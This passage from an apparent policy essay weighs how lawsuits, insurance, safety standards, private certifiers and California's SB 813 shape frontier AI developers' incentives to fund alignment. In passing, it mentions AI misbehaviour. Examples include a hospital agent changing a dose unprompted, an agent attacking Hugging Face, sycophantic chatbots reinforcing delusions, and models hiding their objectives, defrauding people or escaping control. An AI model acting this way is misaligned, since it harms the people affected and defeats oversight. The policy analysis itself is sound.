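OpenAI also says that many other AI products lack its protections for young users. If true, this is mild evidence that lawsuits matter, because other chatbot companies face many of the same regulators but fewer suits. But the claim comes from a defendant, and OpenAI's much larger audience gives it other reasons to act first. Internal documents explaining why the company approved each safeguard would be much better evidence, and the states' lawsuits may reveal some.

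### Do the lawsuits reach alignment research?

Most of the known changes affect who can use a chatbot, for how long, and what parents can control. An age check doesn't change how the model behaves with an adult, and a break reminder doesn't make its answers more honest. Developers can add both without learning anything about why a model behaves as it does.

The complaints about agreeable chatbots are more closely related to alignment. A model rewarded in training for pleasing users may learn to support a delusion instead of questioning it. A developer could respond by studying how training produces this behaviour, or just by adding a filter that detects a crisis and shows a helpline number. The filter is cheaper and easier to explain to a jury. It might also help some users sooner, but it would leave the model's underlying tendency unchanged.

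The states' claims extend beyond conversations with vulnerable users to agents that hack computers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The demand to restrict self-improving models would affect alignment research most directly, because a developer would have to produce evidence of alignment before continuing. No court has granted this demand, and a judge may doubt that a consumer protection law allows such a broad order. If a court did grant it, the parties would have to agree on what counts as evidence of alignment, and no formal consensus standard defines this.

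### Could a developer pay for a catastrophe?

Anthropic has published the most detailed information, in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The company is much richer than that loss suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes, a form of debt, as the company's share price rose. He puts Anthropic's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion and its money on hand at about $131 billion.

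That is enough to pay for the hypothetical $10 billion failure in the earlier example 13 times over. It would also cover a very large payout in the current litigation. Meta recently settled over children's safety for $18 billion (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), and a bill of that size would take about a seventh of Anthropic's money. Anthropic therefore has to expect to pay the damages itself for harms on this scale.

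Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and also erases several trillion dollars of economic output. Anthropic could pay for the direct damage, but doing so would use up three-quarters of its money, and it also has roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. It could pay only a small fraction of the wider loss. Courts would probably not award damages for most of that loss anyway, because they generally restrict claims for purely financial harm by people who suffered no injury or property damage.

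Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of a $3 trillion catastrophe, and that courts would make the developer pay everything it has:

Expected harm: 0.001 × $3 trillion = $3 billion

Developer's expected damages: 0.001 × $131 billion = $131 million

A $500 million alignment programme that halved the risk would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only about $66 million in damages. If an accident would also destroy a business worth $1 trillion on top of its cash, halving the risk would save the owners another $500 million, and the programme would pay for itself. Most of that incentive would come from the value of the business, and that part would exist even without liability if customers or regulators could shut the company down after an accident.

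Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The threat of damages can't deter the worst of these outcomes, because nobody would be left to sue. The warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks such an event is. US companies have to tell investors about material risks, and a long list also helps protect them from shareholders who later complain that they weren't warned.

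### What insurers cover

Anthropic warns in the same filing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for even a smaller and more ordinary claim, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses.

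Insurers often cover companies' use of AI agents without meaning to. Trout and colleagues found that most of the risk from agents falls under "silent coverage", existing policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. For instance, the hospital's professional liability insurer might have to pay for the wrong dose, although it had never asked about the agent. The insurer would have charged the same premium for a safe agent as for a dangerous one, so the hospital would have had no financial reason to ask the developer for better evidence.

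Some insurers have begun excluding AI from their policies, while a few offer explicit cover on inconsistent terms. Exclusions may push customers to demand safer products, since they bear the losses themselves, but can also leave victims with nobody who can pay. Trout and colleagues recommend that for now insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the underlying model. Three such companies account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

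Insurers also lag behind the technology, because they usually set prices from past claims, while the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use new test results instead. They also want insurers to consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, though those audits would lag behind the technology whenever the standards did.

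### When does insurance make companies safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can make the company pay the first part of any loss, charge it more for riskier conduct, monitor it, or refuse to cover it. Insurers can also fund safety research and press for stricter laws.

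In the paper, Cristian Trout first considers whether there is a problem that insurance could correct. A developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, expect a government rescue, or be racing its rivals for customers, and its managers may be too optimistic. Trout finds several of these problems in frontier AI and thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers, because ordinary market pressure is weakest there.

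Whether insurers help depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the competition among insurers. Insurers have sometimes enforced private safety codes and spread good practice. At other times they have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. An insurer that studies how models fail has to recover the cost through its premiums, while a rival that skips the work can charge less.

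For frontier developers, Trout recommends compulsory insurance limited to catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety, because they would all share the losses. The law should not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, since the risk would stay with that developer. Trout expects a broad requirement with low coverage limits to work less well than one limited to catastrophes.

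Trout argues persuasively that the present market is unlikely to provide such cover, but his forecast is about a joint insurer that does not exist, and such an insurer could be reluctant to punish its own members. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the research. The history of Underwriters Laboratories gives some support to both hopes and doubts. Insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity, but more than a century later its ballots twice failed to require brakes on table saws.

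### Other reasons to spend on safety

Even if nobody could sue, a frontier developer would have a direct business reason to fund alignment work, because it uses its own models. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. The company also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives.

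Developers share part of their reputation, which weakens it as a motive for safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic worries about a serious incident involving any company's frontier model, not only its own. A developer that spends more on safety also lowers the risk of a scandal for its rivals, but it can still suffer for their mistakes.

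Competition often discourages caution. Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if more testing is needed, but warns that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A large customer can also object to safety limits. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

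Some of Anthropic's motives come from its staff and its legal form. In its filing, it told investors that there is concern about existential risk "within our organization", and it listed the loss of key employees as another risk. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This lets directors fund alignment work that shareholders would not choose, but doesn't specify how much they must spend. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

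Regulators add pressure that doesn't depend on anyone winning damages. The FTC has sent Anthropic a demand for information, and the EU's AI Office can already ask about monitoring and test design. These questions concern alignment more directly than most of the private lawsuits do.

### Are developers' frameworks becoming an industry custom?

Publishing a safety framework is now close to standard practice among frontier developers. Twelve had published one by the 2025 review, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must have one, and California, New York and Illinois have made frameworks part of their laws. A developer without one would have trouble persuading a jury that it had behaved like a reasonable company in its field.

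The contents of the frameworks are much less uniform, since most companies in that review lacked many of the practices their peers had already adopted. An injured person could therefore show that it is customary to have a framework, but not that it is customary to use any particular safeguard.

Publishing and reporting requirements have become stricter, while promises to slow down look weaker. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's 2026 filing as accepting evaluators who work inside the company, but accepting the other measures in "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry adopts them. That position is understandable, since a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful one. But if every developer waits for the others, none of them creates an industry custom that a court could use to judge the rest.

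A developer that weakens its framework may also give plaintiffs useful evidence. The old version shows what the company once thought it could do, much as Skyjack's safer lift helped show that the older lift could have been better. The company could reply that the safeguard it dropped had proved useless or that models had changed, but it would need records to support this, especially if it dropped the safeguard shortly before an accident.

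### Is liability a strong spur or a weak one?

People who think liability puts strong pressure on developers can point out that developers respond to the risk of a lawsuit, not just to final judgments. The defendants in *Garcia* settled after losing an early ruling, and each new suit lets lawyers demand internal records about what a company knew. State attorneys general have more resources than most families who sue, and can ask courts to order changes to a product. Anthropic's decision to go public adds another risk, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misled them about safety.

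Others can point out that the process has been slow and narrow. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement, and the case produced no public finding on what a safe chatbot requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. If his timing is even roughly right, developers might have to decide how to control such a system before a lawsuit filed today ends.

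The second view is more convincing for alignment research. The strongest evidence of companies responding to lawsuits concerns chatbots' harm to young people, where the victims are known and the safeguards are easy to describe. There is no comparable evidence that fear of damages has led a developer to expand research into deception or delay a model that might escape control. The states' demand for proof of alignment could begin to change that, but only if a court is willing to order such proof.

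## Which rules would keep legal protection tied to current safety practice?

Legal protection for following a standard stays closest to current safety practice if an injured person can defeat it by naming a known, workable safeguard that the developer left out. Other proposals rely on a fixed schedule, a regulator or a private certifier to keep the protection current, or make the developer pay whether or not it followed a standard. Only one proposal, punitive damages for near misses, is designed for catastrophes that no developer could pay for, and no court seems to have tried it.

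Legislators may still want to reward compliance, for example by giving legal protection to developers that meet a standard. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that such protection could freeze safety practices while researchers still understand little about AI safety.

### Protection that expires

Under the simplest rule, a developer that meets the standard gets legal protection for a fixed period, such as a year, and then has to qualify again. The legislature sets the period in advance, so nobody has to decide whether practice has changed.

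The length of the period matters a great deal. In the earlier invented example, best care cost $80 million and standard care $20 million, and a failure under standard care meant $200 million in expected damages if courts required more. Let s be the share of an agent's working life that falls outside the protected period, and q the chance that a court will then require best care. If the risk is spread evenly over the agent's life, best care pays when:

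80 < 20 + 200 × s × q, so s × q must be above 0.3

If an agent stays in use for three years, a developer with one year of protection will go beyond the standard only if q is above 0.45. With two years of protection, q must be above 0.9, so the developer will probably stop at the standard.

Critics can object that a fixed period of protection doesn't follow the pace of research, since a much better safeguard may appear a month after a developer qualifies. And if the developer can renew its protection by meeting the same old standard, the end date doesn't require it to adopt the better safeguard.

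Legislators could address the second point by refusing renewals until the standards committee has reviewed the standard. Delay would then hurt the companies that want protection, whereas Toyota in *Reavis* stood to gain from it. The only way to address the first point is to keep the period short.

### Protection that a better safeguard defeats

A legislature could instead presume that a developer that met the standard took due care, and let the injured person rebut the presumption by proving three facts:

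- The safeguard was publicly known before the injury.
- A comparable developer could feasibly have used it.
- It would probably have prevented the harm.

Under the new rule, the required practice would change as researchers and rival companies published and adopted safeguards, and a court would later determine when they had done so. In Texas, by contrast, a claimant after *Milburn* has to show that the government standard itself was inadequate. The new rule would be closer to ordinary negligence. Its main benefit to developers would be that a judge could end a case early if the claimant proposed no specific safeguard.

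Ramakrishnan suggests a harsher rule for catastrophes. It would apply if a developer wrongfully caused one after leaving out a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and the omission was plausibly a cause. The legislature could then impose penalties or extra damages and make the company's directors and officers personally liable, even if the company could not pay.

Under either rule, a developer gains by adopting a safeguard that a rival has shown to work. It gains much less by introducing one first, so companies may all hold back, as SawStop alleged its competitors did with the table-saw brake. A statute could reduce this problem by counting published research and government tests as proof that a safeguard is feasible. Companies could then no longer prevent courts from considering a safeguard by declining to sell it.

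Developers would reply, fairly, that they can't know which of hundreds of papers a claimant will cite. A grace period would help. If the statute gave companies six months to adopt a safeguard after it was shown to work, the law would lag by six months rather than by however long a committee takes.

### Duties tied to the state of the art

A law can also require whatever is the state of the art at the time, without naming a method, as much of the EU's Code of Practice does. The duty then changes as research advances. The developer first decides what the duty requires, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

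A developer with a legal duty to keep up with current safety practice may only raise its own costs by inventing a better method, as it might under an ordinary negligence rule.

The phrase is also vague, so each side in a lawsuit will choose the meaning that suits it. A legislature could define the phrase and list the subjects the duty covers, leaving only the methods open. The duties that van der Merwe and colleagues propose for study include testing models for misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, protecting the weights of high-risk models from theft, and properly discussing these risks before major decisions.

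They also suggest that a statute could treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence that a developer was not negligent. This would address the fear that a record of a flaw will help only the people suing. The statute would need an exception for developers that document a serious flaw and then ignore it.

### Competing private certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let private bodies decide what current practice requires. His scheme works as follows:

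1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers can choose to join one, which certifies them and audits them every year.
3. A certified developer is safe from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The body can withdraw a developer's protection, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

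The protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm to outsiders from a model that escapes the developer's own systems. It would also seem not to cover the hospital agent that changed a dose unprompted, because nobody misused the agent. A lagging certificate would therefore mostly weaken the incentive to prevent misuse, while the developer would still be liable for many alignment failures. Misuse and alignment failures will be hard to separate when a user tricks an agent into doing something that better training would have prevented.

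Ball compares frontier AI to telephone networks and electricity. People who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks making AI developers pay for every misuse of their models would be as unworkable as making phone companies pay for fraud. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers have more control over misuse than phone companies do. They already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor how people use them. Ball also objects to letting randomly chosen juries write the first safety standards.

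Private bodies could update their standards much faster than an international committee, perhaps by using AI to write new tests. But a certified developer would gain nothing in a misuse case from exceeding its certificate's requirements. One of Ball's variants would preserve more of the incentive to exceed them for the worst harms. It would limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million of property damage, and offer only a rebuttable presumption, or no protection, for larger ones.

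The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses legal protection, so careful companies should avoid lax certifiers. This might work in an industry with dozens of companies, but there are only a few frontier developers. Most of them could use the same lenient certifier, and the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

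### How California dropped the shield

California's SB 813 began in March 2025 as a similar but broader plan. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and considered itself one of the few organisations qualified to certify models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

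To keep methods current, the bill would have made an organisation's approval expire after three years and let the attorney general revoke it sooner if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. The analysis still concluded that the bill set a ceiling, because developers had to do only enough to stay certified. In one of its examples, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but uses it anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

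A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that independent experts could adapt to fast-changing technology more easily than traditional agencies. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already give weight to good private standards, and that injured people should not lose their claims if the standards turned out to be bad. The reply is persuasive because victims should not bear the losses when experts are slow or mistaken, even though experts may be quick and competent.

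In response to the criticism, the bill's author replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care for developers. A Senate committee still kept the revised bill from advancing in May 2025, according to Plural, a legislative tracker. The bill returned in June 2026 with a state commission that would have published minimum and advanced safety standards and reviewed them at least once a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

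The version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the commission nor the shield. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which it must then review regularly. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit, so a claimant could also cite a critical one. The law thus leaves California close to the ordinary US rule and doesn't change a developer's reward for exceeding the standard.

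Much will depend on the auditors. BSA, a software trade group, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for them. The law lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, an independent testing group, investigated the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face with $400,000 worth of AI usage paid for by OpenAI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

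### Letting a jury judge an obvious malfunction

An injured person suing for negligence must normally produce evidence of carelessness before a jury may decide the case, and with frontier AI that will often require an expert. Ramakrishnan proposes that it should be enough to show that the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by behaving much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong such as fraud, or by violating a clear expectation of safety. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence, but would not have to.

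Courts already allow a similar inference for accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was careless. Many states also let a product's obvious malfunction count as evidence of a defect.

This rule works without anyone updating a standard, because it depends on how the model behaved. A hospital agent that changes a dose without being asked violates a clear expectation of safety. The patient could therefore reach a jury without an expert to testify that the published standard was too weak. The claimant in *Howard v. Omni Hotels* lacked that kind of evidence, and Ramakrishnan expects experts who can provide it to be scarce. Many independent testers used to work for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to test the models.

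A developer would gain from anything that made malfunctions rarer, including research that no auditor can see. The gain would be smaller than under strict liability, because the developer could still win some cases by showing that it had been careful.

Jurors who have just heard that an AI system encouraged a suicide may not listen closely to evidence of careful testing, so the rule could become strict liability in practice. Ramakrishnan defends the rule by arguing that such behaviour is strong, though not conclusive, evidence of carelessness. This argument is convincing when a normal test would have revealed the behaviour, but less so when no known method could have found it.

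He also wants to extend the duty of care, because negligence law seldom compensates people who have lost only money. Someone defrauded by an AI agent might have no claim against a developer that never tested the agent for such behavior. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) as a precedent. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank that had failed to supervise an employee who committed fraud. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a bill considered in Rhode Island that year that would have gone further. It would have made developers liable to injured non-users whenever a model's actions would count as negligent or intentional in a person, even if the developer had taken considerable care.

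None of this addresses harm that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that liability could even make matters worse, because a company facing a ruinous claim may rush out riskier models, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, starts from the harms that Ramakrishnan's rule leaves out. In his Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. But if an AI system killed a million people, an example from the essay, no developer could pay the damages.

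Weil therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases, where the developer can pay, if those cases are connected to the larger risk. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making developers expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

To simplify the calculation, suppose that a flaw in an agent has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that the developer can pay at most $100 billion.

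Expected harm from the catastrophe: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Damages the developer expects to pay for it: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

Punitive damages needed after the accident: ($1 billion − $100 million) ÷ 0.05 = $18 billion

The developer now has to account for the whole risk, and no committee has to decide what due care requires. If the developer finds a way to make the flaw less dangerous, it keeps the full saving, whether or not any standard mentions the method.

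The approach depends on warning shots, smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe. If the smaller accident had only a 0.5 percent chance of happening, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the developer could pay. A post for the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. The worst case would be a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage.

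Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes basing the award largely on how closely the two risks move together. If measures that cut the small accidents by 10 percent would cut the catastrophic risk by only 2 percent, a court might award a fifth of the full amount, or $3.6 billion. This is sensible in principle, but nobody yet knows how to measure the relationship, so a court would have to choose between the two sides' experts.

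There are legal obstacles too. Courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and Ramakrishnan points out that the current *Restatement* excludes activities in common use, and AI development may become one. An $18 billion award would be 180 times the compensation for the accident, but the US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

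Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that strict liability ignores the benefits of AI to everyone else. A developer that has to pay whenever somebody misuses code its model wrote will block useful code that most people would use harmlessly. Weil responds by proposing subsidies for the beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy would not change the developer's reason to block that particular code, and no legislature is likely to design a subsidy for each use. His argument is strongest for misuse and weaker when an agent causes harm that its user never wanted, since society loses very little when developers block that behaviour.

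Scholars also disagree about how much tort law should do. Van der Merwe et al. see it as a supplement to regulation, while Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem.

### Faster ways to write standards

Standards bodies could also reduce the lag by working faster. NIST has begun preparing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes with public input and passes to a standards body as a starting point. EN 18286 took 41 months, 29 of them before public enquiry. If a good zero draft had halved the time before enquiry, the standard would still have taken about 26 months.

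The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities. It can work faster than standards bodies because only its members need to agree.

Zero drafts and Forum reports have less legal weight than a finished consensus standard. A zero draft is a proposal that the committee may rewrite, and outsiders have no vote on a Forum report. Neither gives a presumption of conformity in the EU. A US court could admit either as evidence of what developers knew or could have done, and a Forum report would be strongest as evidence against a member that had ignored it. It would be weaker as a defence, because the companies wrote it themselves. The pending state bills that protect developers for following "industry best practices" could strengthen that defence, since a developer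 might cite a Forum report as proof of what those practices are.

Speed alone also does not fix the incentive problem, because full protection removes the legal reward for exceeding even a six-month-old standard. A standard written quickly may also have less legitimacy. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the first version of SB 813 partly because it preferred established bodies such as ISO and ANSI, which balance more interests. Publishing early drafts with clear dates and a warning that they may change would keep some of the benefits of both speed and consensus, because courts could use the drafts as evidence without treating them as settled.

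### One safeguard under three rules

Suppose that in January 2027 researchers publish a safeguard that stops hospital AI agents from changing doses unprompted. Most developers use it by June 2027, and a committee adds it to the standard in January 2030. One developer keeps to the old standard and never installs the safeguard. That developer last qualified for legal protection in December 2026.

| Date of the patient's injury | Protection for two years, with no renewal under the old standard | Presumption that a known, feasible safeguard defeats | Strict liability |
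|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Developer protected | Probably protected, unless the patient can show that the safeguard was ready to use | Developer pays |
| September 2027 | Developer protected | Presumption fails and the jury decides | Developer pays |
| March 2029 | Protection has ended and ordinary negligence applies | Presumption fails and the jury decides | Developer pays |

Under a safe harbour with no end date, the developer would stay protected for 31 months after the safeguard became common. The two-year limit would reduce this to 18 months, and the presumption would reduce it to almost nothing. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to install the safeguard in January 2027 if the safeguard costs less than the harm it would prevent.

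### How the proposals compare

These ratings are judgements, since most of the proposals have never operated.

| Proposal | Speed | Certainty for developers | Risk of capture by industry | Reach to catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring protection | Set by the statute | High until the end date | High if companies influence renewals | Low |
| Presumption that a known safeguard defeats | Months | Medium | Low, unless rivals all avoid a safeguard | Low, but higher if executives are personally liable |
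| State-of-the-art duty | Moves with research | Low | Medium, because developers interpret it first | Medium if a regulator can act before harm occurs |
| Ball's private certifiers | Potentially months | High for misuse claims | High | Medium if audits find dangers before release |
| SB 813 as enacted | Depends on the auditors | Low | Medium | Low, because audits are voluntary |
| Malfunction rule | Immediate | Low | Low | Low |
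| Strict liability with punitive damages | Immediate | Low, because awards are hard to predict | Low | High in theory, if near misses come first |
| Zero drafts and Forum reports | Months to about two years | Low, because they are only evidence | High for the Forum, lower for NIST | Low |

Some of these rules would work well together. A legislature could presume due care for developers that meet a standard, let claimants rebut that presumption by naming a known safeguard the developer didn't use, and still send obvious malfunctions to a jury. It would have to say which rule prevails when a certified model malfunctions and the claimant can't name a safeguard. Letting the jury decide would protect against standards that have become outdated for the whole industry, but would give developers less certainty in return for complying.

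Ramakrishnan thinks changes to liability rules will not be enough for the largest harms. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.
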